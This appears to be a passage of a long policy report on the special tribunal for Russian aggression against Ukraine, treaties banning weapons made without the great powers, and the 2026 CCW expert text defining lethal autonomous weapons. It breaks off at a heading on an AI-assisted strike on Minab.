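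Ukraine's prosecutor general refers cases to the tribunal, whose own prosecutor then decides whether to investigate. Three judges hear a trial and five hear an appeal. The judges come from a roster of fifteen, no two of the same nationality. The tribunal may try only those "who bear the greatest responsibility" for the aggression against Ukraine, and it cannot try anyone for war crimes.

The drafters hardly had to write a definition, because they copied the first paragraph of Article 8 bis word for word, along with the general formula from the second. They left out the seven examples but told the judges to take into account Resolution 3314, which contains them. The judges must also take into account the General Assembly's resolutions on Ukraine, several of which already describe Russia's conduct as aggression. A defence lawyer would object that those resolutions were political votes, and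 the judges remain free to disagree with them.

The drafters added a sentence that is not in the ICC's statute, saying that an act that meets the "manifest" threshold also counts as a "war of aggression". They probably wanted to match Ukraine's criminal code, so that no defendant could claim the crime was invented after the event.

### The problem of sitting leaders

The wording of the crime caused less trouble than deciding whom the tribunal could try. International law gives officials two kinds of protection from foreign courts. Functional immunity covers their official acts and continues after they leave office. Personal immunity covers everything a serving head of state, head of government or foreign minister does, but ends when they leave office.

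The tribunal's statute removes functional immunity but partly protects the three office-holders. The prosecutor may investigate them without coercion, draw up an indictment and publish the charges. But the judge may not confirm the indictment, and must suspend the case until the person leaves office or their own state waives the immunity.

Once a judge has confirmed an indictment, the tribunal may try defendants in their absence, though they can demand a new trial if they later appear. It could therefore try Sergei Shoigu, the former defence minister, or Valery Gerasimov, the army chief, without either being present, but it could not do so with Vladimir Putin while he remains president.

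According to Just Security, an American legal website, the Baltic states and others argued that a tribunal backed by the Council of Europe was international enough to ignore the immunity of heads of state, while the G7 countries feared a precedent that later tribunals could use against sitting leaders. Three G7 members, France, the United Kingdom and Canada, had also resisted a wider role for the ICC, and here they were protecting their own future leaders more than Putin. This supports the pessimistic reading, because even governments that badly wanted Russia judged would not accept a general rule to achieve it.

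Opinions on the compromise vary. Iryna Mudra, of the Ukrainian president's office, said Russia's current leaders "will not escape responsibility" because the prosecutor can present the charges publicly (European Pravda, *Ukrainian President's Office explains how special tribunal on Russian aggression will work*, 2025). *The Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression against Ukraine and Immunities* (Opinio Juris, 2026) concedes that the statute may feel "underwhelming" but argues that it follows the law. In a 2002 case about a Belgian arrest warrant for Congo's foreign minister, the International Court of Justice held that a serving minister was immune from foreign courts, but that a foreign court could act once he left office or his state waived the immunity. The tribunal's suspension ends under the same two conditions. The court also mentioned trial before "certain international criminal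 courts", and the Baltic argument was that this tribunal is one.

### Ten members out of at least seventeen

On 15 May 2026, 36 states and the European Union adopted an agreement to run and pay for the tribunal. It was an enlarged partial agreement, which lets some Council of Europe members act without the rest and include non-members. This allowed the supporters to go ahead despite reluctant members as well as Russia. According to the Council of Europe's *Special Tribunal for Ukraine*, 34 of the 46 members took part. Hungary, Serbia, Slovakia and Turkey were among the twelve that did not.

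The Council had invited all 141 states that voted for the General Assembly's March 2022 resolution against the invasion. By May, the only states outside Europe to have accepted were Australia and Costa Rica. Berset later put the total at 39 states and the EU, according to Lenta.ru's *ЕС и 39 стран захотели присоединиться к спецтрибуналу против России* (2026). The United States, Canada and Japan voted for the 2022 resolution, but none was among the founders.

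Adopting the agreement did not bring it into force, because each state first has to complete its own procedures, usually a vote in parliament. Ukraine's parliament voted to join on 25 November 2026, and Zelensky signed the law three days later. That made Ukraine the tenth state to join, after the United Kingdom, Estonia, Iceland, Lithuania, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal and Sweden, according to BlackSeaNews' *Зеленський підписав закон про приєднання України до Керівного комітету Спецтрибуналу*.

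The Council of Europe's *135th Session of the Committee of Ministers* (2026) records the founders' agreement that the number of ratifications needed "will be higher than 16", which means at least seven more after Ukraine. People often give the number as 16, and УНН's *До запуску Спецтрибуналу за агресію рф бракує 6 ратифікацій* (2026) reported that Ukraine's foreign minister spoke of at least six more. The founders must also accept the budget, and every major contributor must agree to the start. Germany, France and Italy, which will presumably pay large shares, had not finished their procedures by late November.

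Even then the tribunal will begin without the power to try anyone. In the first phase, which the Netherlands will host in The Hague, staff will take up their posts and judges will write the rules of procedure. Moving to the second phase requires the approval of two-thirds of the members, including all the major contributors. Each major contributor therefore has a veto over that step, as Russia has a veto in the forum that Ukraine's allies left. This is a much smaller obstacle because those governments want the tribunal to exist, but it could matter if a peace deal made prosecution inconvenient.

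*Tribunal for the crime of aggression against Ukraine* (2026) describes the tribunal as the first international one for aggression since Nuremberg and Tokyo. Almost five years into the full-scale war, it has no sitting judges. This pace is still fairly quick for a body that had to be negotiated, financed and ratified from nothing. The ICC's members took seven and a half years just to activate the court's jurisdiction over aggression after adopting the Kampala text.

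### Three treaties made without the great powers

The same method has a longer history in weapons law. Three times since the 1990s, governments that could not get a ban through a forum that required consensus have written one elsewhere.

| | Landmines, 1997 | Cluster munitions, 2008 | Nuclear weapons, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Where talks had stalled** | The CCW restricted anti-personnel mines in 1996 but did not ban them | The CCW could not agree in 2006 to negotiate a ban | The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva had produced no treaty since the 1990s |
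| **What the willing states did** | Canada invited governments to sign a ban within about a year | Norway invited governments to a separate process | The General Assembly voted to hold negotiations |
| **Members today** | About 160 | About 110 | More than 70 |
| **Who stayed out** | The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel | The same six, and Ukraine | All nine nuclear-armed states and every NATO member |

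Speed was one advantage. States signed the landmine treaty fourteen months after Canada's invitation in October 1996, and agreed on the cluster munitions text about eighteen months after the CCW's failure.

Going ahead without the states that object also frees negotiators from the compromises that consensus requires. At the landmine talks, the United States asked for an exception for Korea and a delay before the ban took effect. Delegates could have adopted the text by a two-thirds vote, so they did not have to give way, and the United States stayed out. The resulting treaty was a plain prohibition that went further than any CCW text on mines has.

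The consensus rule can also work against the big powers. After the cluster munitions ban was adopted, the United States, Russia and China were willing to consider a weaker CCW protocol on the same weapons. In 2011 about fifty states, many of them members of the ban, refused to endorse the lower standard, and the protocol failed.

### What the outsiders did

Campaigners argue that a ban changes the behaviour of states that never join, because it stigmatises the weapon. Landmines are their best case. More than fifty countries once made anti-personnel mines, and only about a dozen still do. Legal trade in them has almost stopped. The United States has not used them since the Gulf War of 1991, apart from one reported incident in Afghanistan in 2002. Recorded deaths and injuries from mines and leftover explosives fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013.

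Some of this would have happened without the treaty. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, five years before the ban, and its wars after 1991 gave it little reason to lay minefields. Countries outside the treaty that did have a reason laid them. India and Pakistan mined their border during a military standoff in 2001 and 2002. Russia has mined large parts of Ukraine, and the yearly casualty count worldwide has climbed back above 6,000. In November 2024 the United States agreed to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, which was a member of the treaty.

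The record on cluster munitions is similar. The last American manufacturer stopped making them in 2016, citing falling demand and political pressure. The Pentagon had promised to stop using the less reliable types after 2018, but it dropped the deadline in 2017. From 2023 it shipped large numbers of cluster munitions to Ukraine. Russia and Ukraine have both fired them throughout the war.

No nuclear-armed state has given up a warhead because of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, and China has been enlarging its arsenal. The treaty's supporters hoped the weapons would slowly lose legitimacy, which is hard to measure, and never expected quick disarmament.

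So a ban seems to influence outsiders when the weapon is of little use to them, and much less when they think they need it. That is a problem for a ban on autonomous weapons. *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has called drones "the biggest battlefield innovation in a generation". Most drones still have a human pilot, but the jamming of radio links gives armies a strong reason to let drones finish an attack alone.

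### Members that left

Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the landmine treaty. All five border Russia, and they argued that they could not safely give up a defensive weapon that Russia uses freely. In March 2025, Lithuania had already become the first state to leave the cluster munitions treaty.

Leaving the landmine treaty was legally harder for Ukraine. A state can leave on six months' notice, but if it is at war, its exit does not take effect until the war ends. Ukraine therefore declared in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and several members objected.

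These departures do more damage than the great powers' refusal to join, because the five were not hostile to international law. All of them helped to found the tribunal for Ukraine, which would judge Russia, and Estonia and Lithuania were among the first to complete their procedures for joining it. Yet all five left a treaty that limited their own defences. The threat to them is real, so their position isn't hypocritical, but it shows how much a treaty among willing states depends on its members feeling safe.

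Norway also borders Russia but has stayed in, and about 97 per cent of the members remain. The treaty has survived its first serious test, but it has lost the members most likely to fight a war that would strain it.

### The votes in the General Assembly

The states willing to act on autonomous weapons are in the majority. On 6 November 2025 the General Assembly's disarmament committee adopted a resolution on these weapons by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). It was the third such resolution in three years. In 2026 the campaign counted 163 states in favour (*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

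Support for moving the talks out of Geneva is weaker than these totals suggest. The 2025 resolution called on the CCW's parties to finish their set of elements "with a view to future negotiation" and did not order negotiations anywhere else. The previous year's resolution had led to informal consultations in New York in May 2025, which 96 states attended, but the new one only encouraged states to hold "further exchanges". A government could vote for the 2025 resolution and still want the CCW to keep control.

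Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) reports that by August 2026, 130 countries had expressed support for a legally binding instrument and more than 70 were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. The number ready to negotiate on that basis had been 42 a year earlier.

In November 2026 seven of the keenest states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) asked the CCW's review conference to launch negotiations, without success. The Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, as saying afterwards, "Diplomats are very slow." The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted negotiations to begin by the end of 2026, when he leaves office.

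### Three ways out of the blocked forum

The least drastic way to go ahead is through the CCW itself. Under Article 8 of the convention, any party can propose a new protocol, and if a majority of the 128 parties (at least 65) agrees, the UN must call a conference, open to all states, to negotiate it. Stop Killer Robots counted 66 parties among the states ready to negotiate on the experts' text, though some might hesitate to force the issue against Russia and the United States.

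Article 8 also requires the conference to adopt a protocol "in the same manner as this Convention", which governments adopted by consensus in 1980. A majority can start the negotiations, but Russia could therefore argue that it still has a veto over the result.

The General Assembly could instead call a conference with its own voting rules, as it did for the nuclear ban. It approved that conference in December 2016 by 113 votes to 35, with 13 abstentions. A similar mandate on autonomous weapons would pass easily if the 130 states that say they want a binding instrument voted for it. They have not tried, which suggests many of them are still reluctant to break with the CCW.

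A single government could also invite the others, as Canada and Norway did. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that the states most committed to binding rules are increasingly prepared to go outside the CCW if it remains blocked. He thinks their choice depends on whether the experts' work in 2027 and 2028 produces anything meaningful. If that work fails and a government then moves as fast as Canada or Norway did, a treaty could exist by about 2030.

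### The argument for staying in the CCW

Russia and the United Kingdom have both long argued that talks on autonomous weapons belong in the CCW. Their main reason is that it includes the leading military powers, and a treaty without them would bind mostly states that have no such weapons. Such a treaty might also ease the pressure on the major powers to agree to anything.

A modest rule that covers a weapon's main users may protect more civilians than a strict one that does not. Landmines provide the best evidence for this view. China, India, Pakistan, Russia, the United States and Israel refused the 1997 ban but accepted the CCW's weaker 1996 rules, which require armies to record and mark minefields, among other things.

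The reply is that a state can help negotiate a rule without agreeing to be bound by it. Russia could spend years weakening a protocol and then decline to join it. Accepting a rule doesn't guarantee compliance either. Russia is bound by the CCW's mine rules, but human rights groups have documented Russian mines in Ukraine that appear to break them. The CCW also doesn't include every military that matters. Iran, whose attack drones Russia has used by the thousand, is not a party.

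The two forums can also coexist, as they have for mines, where the 1996 rules still apply to the states that refused the ban. But in 2011, members of the strict treaty on cluster munitions blocked a weaker protocol for everyone else. Supporters of a separate treaty on autonomous weapons would have to decide in advance whether to tolerate a weaker one in Geneva, and they would probably be wise to tolerate it.

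### What a treaty among the willing could do

The tribunal for Ukraine is not a ready model for judging the use of autonomous weapons. Ukraine could delegate its jurisdiction to a tribunal because aggressive war was already a crime, both under its own criminal code and under the law applied at Nuremberg. Using an autonomous weapon is not yet a crime in itself, so the willing states would have to write the offence first and could apply it only to later attacks.

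Members of the treaty could then add the offence to their national law and prosecute anyone who committed it on their territory. But a captured soldier from a non-member state would have a good defence. Prisoners of war are immune from prosecution for acts that the law of war permits, and the soldier's government would argue that a treaty it never joined could not make a lawful attack unlawful. The leaders who planned the invasion of Ukraine cannot use that defence, because no state claims that aggression is lawful.

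A separate treaty would allow stronger rules. Stop Killer Robots and the ICRC both want to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and Stop Killer Robots complains that the experts' draft does not deal with them. Such a ban is unlikely to survive in a forum where the United States and Russia can block it, but it would have a reasonable chance among the seventy or so states that are ready to negotiate.

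Even those states would face awkward choices. The cluster munitions treaty exempts certain weapons that release fewer than ten bomblets, each of which must be able to "detect and engage a single target object". Germany's SMArt 155 artillery shell, which releases two bomblets that search for armoured vehicles as they fall, fits this exemption. In 2008 the delegates regarded a bomblet that finds its own target as more humane because it is less likely to leave duds behind. Such a bomblet might now count as an autonomous weapon under the usual description. Germany, France and Sweden, which make shells of this type, would have to decide whether to restrict a weapon they had protected.

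As with the earlier treaties, Latin American, African and Pacific states and much of western Europe would probably join, while the main military powers would probably stay out. Poland, Finland and the Baltic states would be unlikely to join so soon after leaving the landmine treaty. Ukraine, which is developing these weapons while at war, would also be unlikely to join, though it has more reason than almost any other country to want Russia held to the law.

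## Does the text agreed in 2026 define a violation?

The four readings differ on how much governments settled on 4 September 2026, when the CCW's expert group adopted its set of elements. The text describes an autonomous weapon fairly precisely, but its prohibitions mostly repeat rules that already bind every army. A judge could usually decide from the text alone whether a weapon was autonomous, but would need the rest of humanitarian law to decide whether somebody had broken a rule by using it.

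This is partly because the CCW's parties had asked the group for the elements of "an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Delegates therefore had to word the rules without knowing whether the rules would be binding.

### From informal meetings to a draft

The parties took up the subject in 2013, when they asked their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists three such meetings, in 2014, 2015 and 2016. At the end of 2016 the parties set up a formal group, open to all of them, which began work in 2017. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, mostly reminders that existing law applies and that people remain responsible. In 2023 it agreed that nobody may use an autonomous weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law.

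The parties gave the group its latest task at their meeting of 15 to 17 November 2023, according to the CCW High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025). The group met for thirty formal days over the next three years, and Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador, chaired it. From the second session of 2024, the delegates worked on a "rolling text", which he revised as they commented on it.

### The draft of December 2025

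The CCW GGE on LAWS's rolling text, as it stood on 18 December 2025, shows what delegates had provisionally accepted before the final bargaining. It opens with a note that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus".

The draft characterised an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target unaided, and added three notes. Under the first, a weapon still counted if a person had set the parameters of its targets, so the Harpy would be included. Under the second, it still counted if people used it only to damage objects. The third made the characterisation "without prejudice" to later changes, including the exclusion of some types of weapon.

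The text prohibited the use of any autonomous weapon that was inherently indiscriminate or caused unnecessary suffering, or whose effects in an attack its users could not anticipate and limit. It also prohibited aiming one at civilians. Under another paragraph, states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, except for the few they needed for training and for developing countermeasures. The landmine treaty has a similar exception.

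The draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed measures that states "should" take to ensure it. States should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and restrict the weapon to military objects. They should prevent it from significantly changing its own mission, including by learning during use, and be able to switch it off or have it disable itself.

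Under the draft, responsibility could not pass to a machine. States had to ensure that individuals were accountable for the use of these weapons and have effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents. The draft gave no outside body a role in this.

The measures on control came closest to describing a new kind of violation. An officer who set no limit on the area or the time would have departed from a specific instruction, whether or not a civilian died. But the measures used the word "should", so the officer's government would not have broken a rule.

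When the group met in March 2026, some delegations objected to terms such as "human control" because they do not appear in the existing treaties. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, records Pakistan's reply that states should ask whether a safeguard meets the challenges of this century. The ICRC said the text should restate the law, clarify it and add specific measures. Belgium warned against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree".

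In den Bosch circulated a draft final report on 7 July that no longer contained the restriction to military objects. The ICRC wanted the restriction back in a stricter form, limited to objects that are military by nature. The draft also contained a new requirement that the weapon's functions be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

### The last week

On Thursday 3 September, In den Bosch presented a revised draft to the group. The automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records his reasons for each change. He had removed the paragraph on making, stockpiling and transferring unlawful autonomous weapons. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty. He thought "should" was no better because it might weaken obligations that states already had. He left the matter for possible future negotiations.

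The same difficulty affected the rest of the text. Delegates can write "must" in a paragraph that restates existing law, because nobody takes on a new duty. But any verb strong enough to create a new duty looks like treaty language. So while the document's legal force was undecided, new rules were much harder to keep in the text than existing ones.

Elsewhere, In den Bosch borrowed wording that every party had already accepted, as the Kampala negotiators did with Resolution 3314. He rewrote the next paragraph in language from the CCW's preamble. He also cut back a paragraph near the end, probably the one on investigating incidents, so that it would not interfere in states' internal affairs.

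The delegations' first reactions were mostly favourable, though several opposed further cuts. Switzerland called the draft the minimum basis for moving forward, and Brazil thought any further dilution would be untenable. Austria and Brazil both regretted the loss of the paragraph on manufacturing. Armenia would have liked the draft to address the risk that buyers divert these weapons to others. Portugal and France reminded the others that they were not writing a treaty, and Portugal concluded that delegates could therefore be more flexible. Because the draft's legal force was undecided, some governments found it easier to accept phrases they disliked, while others found it easier to insist on removing them.

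More cuts followed. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes to provisions with wide support. By its account the final version:

- dropped the references to designing and developing the weapons
- narrowed the scope from international law as a whole to humanitarian law
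- cut the reference to ethical considerations
- removed predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability

On the Thursday, In den Bosch was still defending a paragraph whose terms some delegations did not recognise as agreed terms of humanitarian law, and he had added explanations of what they meant. The disputed terms were almost certainly the four that included predictability, in which case they disappeared from the text within about a day and a half.

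Human Rights Watch may slightly overstate how much the scope narrowed. When In den Bosch summarised the adopted text, he described its requirement of control as serving "international law applicable in armed conflict", which could include a little more than humanitarian law. Neither phrase would cover police use of these weapons in peacetime.

The word order also changed. In December the draft referred to "human judgement and control". By September the Americans, the Turkish delegate and In den Bosch were all saying "control and human judgment", in which "human" no longer clearly describes "control". The United States had refused the term "human control" in March, so the new order probably mattered to it. The change would give a lawyer some room to argue that software can supply the control as long as a person supplies the judgment. Human Rights Watch reads the final text as requiring human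 control and judgment, and most governments at the talks would agree.

The delegates finished in the early hours of Saturday 5 September, but the report is dated Friday because In den Bosch had suggested stopping the clock. The following week, according to the United Nations transcript, Austria complained to the CCW's preparatory committee that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" to the table at the last minute, after three years' work, and that important paragraphs had gone. Austria also predicted that another mandate merely to discuss the subject would not settle what the last week had left open.

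Austria wanted to use the text as the basis for negotiations and did not ask to reopen it. Human Rights Watch took the same view and counted 76 states in favour of negotiating, 70 of them parties to the CCW. This reasoning resembles that of the governments that accepted a flawed definition of aggression in 1974 because it gave them something to build on.

### A formation and a class of targets

Paragraph 25, which describes the weapon, took up much of the final week. Under the first sentence of its first sub-paragraph, a weapon still counts as autonomous if a person has set only the characteristics of its potential targets. The second sentence excludes a weapon sent against a specific target or a "specific group of targets".

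Delegates argued over where to put the word "specific". Panama, Colombia and Bangladesh preferred "a group of specific targets". According to a second United Nations transcript, from earlier in the week, Bangladesh's delegate explained that if "specific" came before "group", a weapon might be allowed to pick individual targets from a broad category, but if it came before "targets", a person would have to have chosen every one. Spain and South Korea saw no need to move the word.

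The word "specific" stayed in the text, and In den Bosch answered the objection by reading out an understanding before the adoption. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that a specific group means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation they had identified. A weapon that itself selects which objects to attack from a category or class remains within the description.

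If a crew sees ten tanks moving along a road and launches a weapon to attack that column, the crew has selected the group, so paragraph 25 does not apply. If the crew instead sends the weapon to search a valley and attack any tank it finds, the weapon selects the targets, and paragraph 25 applies.

The same missile might do both jobs. *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), an American statement to the group, gives a similar example of a missile that can recognise tanks. Under the American military's definitions, its label depends on how a crew uses it. The missile is semi-autonomous when an operator picks out a tank and fires at it, but autonomous when the operator sends it to loiter over an area and find tanks for itself.

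In den Bosch understood the text differently. He said that the words "is capable of" govern the whole description, and that the group had considered and rejected tests based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. On that view, a missile that can find its own targets is always an autonomous weapon, even when a crew fires it at a column they have already found. But the exclusion for a specific group depends on what the crew did before the attack. He asked delegates to read the two sentences "together and consistently", which does not settle which one prevails for this missile. A government that wanted its missile excluded would cite the crew's choice of target, while its critics would cite what the missile can do.

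The problem gets harder as time passes. If the column drives into a village while the weapon is on its way, and two buses are now among the tanks, the crew's choice is out of date. Ireland told the group that the longer a weapon operates and the further it travels, the less reliable the operator's original assessment becomes. Brazil proposed adding words about the time and circumstances of the attack, and Germany, Panama, Nigeria, Ireland and New Zealand were interested or in favour. The understanding that In den Bosch read out has no time limit, so under it a formation the crew identified an hour ago still counts as identified.

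Paragraph 25 probably excludes many of the drones now in use. When a pilot chooses a vehicle and software completes the attack after the radio link fails, the pilot has chosen a specific target. Excluded weapons remain subject to humanitarian law, but the measures on control would not apply to them. Ireland called the second sentence a loophole for this reason. Germany also wanted a broad description and worried about excluding too many fire-and-forget weapons.

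Delegates also disagreed about whether the weapon has to be lethal. South Korea wanted to add "with lethal force" to the main description, to reassure governments that thought the group was straying from its mandate on lethal weapons. Panama answered that lethality has no legal basis in humanitarian law, which also protects civilians from injury and their property from attack. The group kept its earlier compromise. The word "lethal" stays in the name, but using a weapon only against a radar or a bridge does not exclude it from the description.

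Despite these doubts, the description is a real achievement, because governments had disagreed for a decade about whether autonomous weapons could be described. The boundary is now clear for a weapon that selects its own targets from within a class, and most of the remaining argument concerns weapons that a person has aimed at something.

### Which prohibitions are new

The table sets the main rules in the drafts beside existing law.

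| Rule | Already law? | In the adopted text? |
|---|---|---|
| No use of inherently indiscriminate weapons or those that cause unnecessary suffering | Yes | Yes |
| No attacks on civilians | Yes | Yes |
| No use if the effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Mostly | Yes |
| Control and human judgment | Implied but not stated | Yes |
| No making, stockpiling or transfer of unlawful autonomous weapons | Only partly | No, removed on 3 September |
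| Use only against military objects | Partly: armies may also attack civilian objects that the enemy is using | No, gone by July |
| Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable functions | No | No, removed in the last days |

The 1977 protocol already bans attacks by any means whose effects an army cannot limit as the law requires. The surviving prohibition in the third row adds that users must be able to anticipate the effects. For an artillery shell, the two requirements are nearly the same, since anyone who can aim it knows roughly what it will do. But if a drone's software chooses its targets, a commander might limit its effects by confining it to a small area without being able to predict which vehicles it would attack there.

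The ICRC valued this rule mainly in combination with the requirement of predictability and reliability. In its August paper, it argued that the two together turn the old ban on indiscriminate attacks into something an army can apply. The predictability and reliability requirement is now gone, so commanders must still anticipate what a weapon will do, but the text contains much less on the properties a weapon needs to make that possible.

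Suppose an officer sends a drone to search thirty square kilometres of farmland for armoured vehicles over six hours, and it kills a farmer. Tests have shown that its software mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle about once in twenty encounters, so the officer could anticipate some mistakes. The drone is certainly an autonomous weapon, but it is not inherently indiscriminate, and nobody aimed it at civilians. Whether the officer violated the adopted text depends on whether the limits on area and time were tight enough, given how many tractors there were, what the attack could gain and whether a safer method was available. The general rules on proportionality and precaution already raise those questions.

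If the July wording had survived, a lawyer could have begun with the test results and asked whether an error rate of one in twenty was "adequately" reliable. That word is also vague, but there would have been a second way to find a violation, based on the weapon and its records and not only on the officer's judgment on the day.

According to a teaser for an essay on Articles of War, the Lieber Institute's law blog, the final report "does little more than reiterate" existing humanitarian law. The individual prohibitions support this. The exception is the language on control and human judgment, which no weapons treaty contains in those words. Whether it amounts to a new rule depends on how governments interpret it, and at least one has stated on record that it does not.

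### Beside the texts on aggression

The comparison below is an inference, because none of the Geneva sources compares the set of elements with the definitions of aggression. The newer text looks less finished on four points than Resolution 3314 did in 1974.

Clauses in the 1974 definition of aggression left the Charter and the right of self-determination intact, and the Kampala understandings preserved the rest of international law. The clause in paragraph 25 instead leaves the description itself open to change, including the exclusion of certain types of weapon. Under the 1974 definition, the Security Council could add acts to the list, but no government kept a right to reopen the list for its own benefit. A state that makes loitering missiles could accept paragraph 25 in September 2026 and propose an exception for those missiles in 2027.

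Both methods governments used to record their interpretations of aggression reappeared in Geneva on the same evening. In den Bosch's understandings on paragraph 25 served the same purpose as those adopted at Kampala, but had less authority. Members negotiated the Kampala understandings and annexed them to a resolution, whereas in Geneva the chair read the understandings out and asked whether anyone wished to speak. Only Türkiye did, and its delegate began by saying he would not discuss paragraph 25. The silence on that paragraph is some evidence that the others agreed. If the text ever becomes a treaty, judges could consult the understandings as part of its drafting history when the wording is unclear.

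Türkiye's own statement is closer to the ones that Japan and Romania made in 1974, but it goes a good deal further. Its delegate joined the consensus on the basis that:

- the set of elements creates no legal obligations
- each "must" reflects duties that a state already has, and applies only to that extent
- the wording does not show what customary law requires of every state
- control and human judgment set no new standard and do not mean constant direct control
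- nobody may read the report as requiring states to share source code or training data

Türkiye never joined the 1977 protocol, the source of the duty to review new weapons. December's draft used "should" for those reviews, and the September text changed it to "must". Türkiye interprets the change as adding no obligation for it, because each state carries out reviews according to its own obligations. Its delegate also repeated his government's view that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding treaty. He asked for the statement to be recorded, and In den Bosch agreed.

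Türkiye's statement does not bind other governments, but it means nobody can later say that Türkiye accepted more. A few days later, Russia similarly welcomed the report while maintaining that its position on new rules was unchanged.

In 1974, governments decided that the definition of aggression they were adopting would be guidance for the Security Council. In Rome in 1998, they agreed that the new International Criminal Court would have jurisdiction over the crime of aggression, but postponed defining it. The Geneva group instead described the weapon and listed the rules first, leaving governments to decide later whether to be bound. This order matters because anyone negotiating the wording in 2027 will know that it could still become law.

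The text on autonomous weapons also has no provision on who decides whether someone has broken it. The 1974 definition named the Security Council, and most of the Kampala compromise was about the role of the International Criminal Court. The set of elements gives each state the duty to prevent and investigate violations. The group never got as far as debating an outside body, since some delegations thought even the paragraph on states' own investigations went too far.

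### The mandate of November 2026

The expert group had recommended that the Seventh Review Conference endorse the set of elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the conference's committee on autonomous weapons, published a draft mandate on 23 October. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the mandate provided for fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a "draft protocol" by 2028. The seven states that wanted faster progress, including Austria, had asked for twenty-five days and a draft protocol in 2027.

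Because a CCW protocol is binding, the dispute over the mandate was also a dispute over the legal nature of the text.

Russia blocked the adoption of the agenda when the conference opened on 16 November, in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The conference ran past its planned last day, ending just before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, describes an all-night session that could not overcome Russian objections. The resulting mandate is "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument, and it no longer includes the words "negotiate" or "protocol".

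The experts are to draft the substance in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether the parties should adopt a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to Jurist. The parties will therefore decide on legal force last, and that decision also needs consensus.

Accounts differ on who was responsible. The Guardian report concentrated on Russia's objections. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reproduces a Swiss news report that singles out the United States among the states opposed to a specific mandate. Jurist names both and gives different reasons for each. The Americans preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law was enough. These accounts are compatible, because in a body that works by consensus the most determined objector attracts the attention and others with similar views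 can stay quiet. Türkiye, for example, had recorded its opposition to a binding instrument in September. There was no vote, so there is no full list of the opponents.

China's position is less clear. In September its delegate supported the "continuous development of rules" for new technologies within the CCW and hoped for a mandate acceptable to everyone. That leaves more room for a binding text than the Russian or American position does, but it does not commit China to one.

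The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the result a significant step forward, while campaigners called it the lowest common denominator. The Swiss have a point, because the group may now draft an instrument, when before it could only formulate elements of one. But under the mandate, delegates will still have to choose between "shall" and "should" without knowing what kind of document they are writing, which did more than anything else to weaken the text in September.

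### Wording to look for in 2028

A draft protocol that made the control measures duties, with "shall" in front of the limits on area, duration and number of attacks, would strongly support the hopeful reading. Vague terms would not count against it, since "manifest" is vague too. The return of a provision deleted in September, such as the ban on manufacturing or the requirement of reliability, would be even better evidence, because it would suggest that a deleted paragraph can survive as a draft, as the Soviet list of 1933 did.

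A different result would favour the view that governments accept definitions but not judges. The protocol might have firm verbs and a good description of the weapon, but let each state determine what control requires "in accordance with" its own obligations. It would have no inspections, reports or complaints procedure. Türkiye's statement already contains most of the necessary language. Supporters of the hopeful reading could also claim such a protocol as a success, so the clauses on supervision will be better evidence of which reading is right than the definition will.

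If governments settle for a non-binding framework in which every "must" refers back to existing treaties, Russia and the United States will have got the outcome they argued for. The clearest sign would be a statement in the text itself, not just from one delegation, that control and human judgment add nothing to humanitarian law. The framework would probably come with a voluntary exchange of national practice.

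The case for going ahead without the objectors would be strongest if the group reached 2028 with no text, or with one less substantial than that of September 2026. An earlier sign might come in 2027 if Austria, Mexico and the other five circulated their own draft protocol, with a ban on weapons that target people and the lost paragraph on manufacturing. They would then have a text ready to take to another forum.

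## Could any court judge an AI-assisted strike?

Even a precise rule on AI weapons would need somebody to apply it. People who think existing law is enough believe courts and armies can already deal with violations, while those who read the aggression record pessimistically expect that no court will have power over the states that matter most. A strike on an Iranian school in February 2026 tests both views, because American forces were using software that day to help choose targets.

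### The strike on Minab

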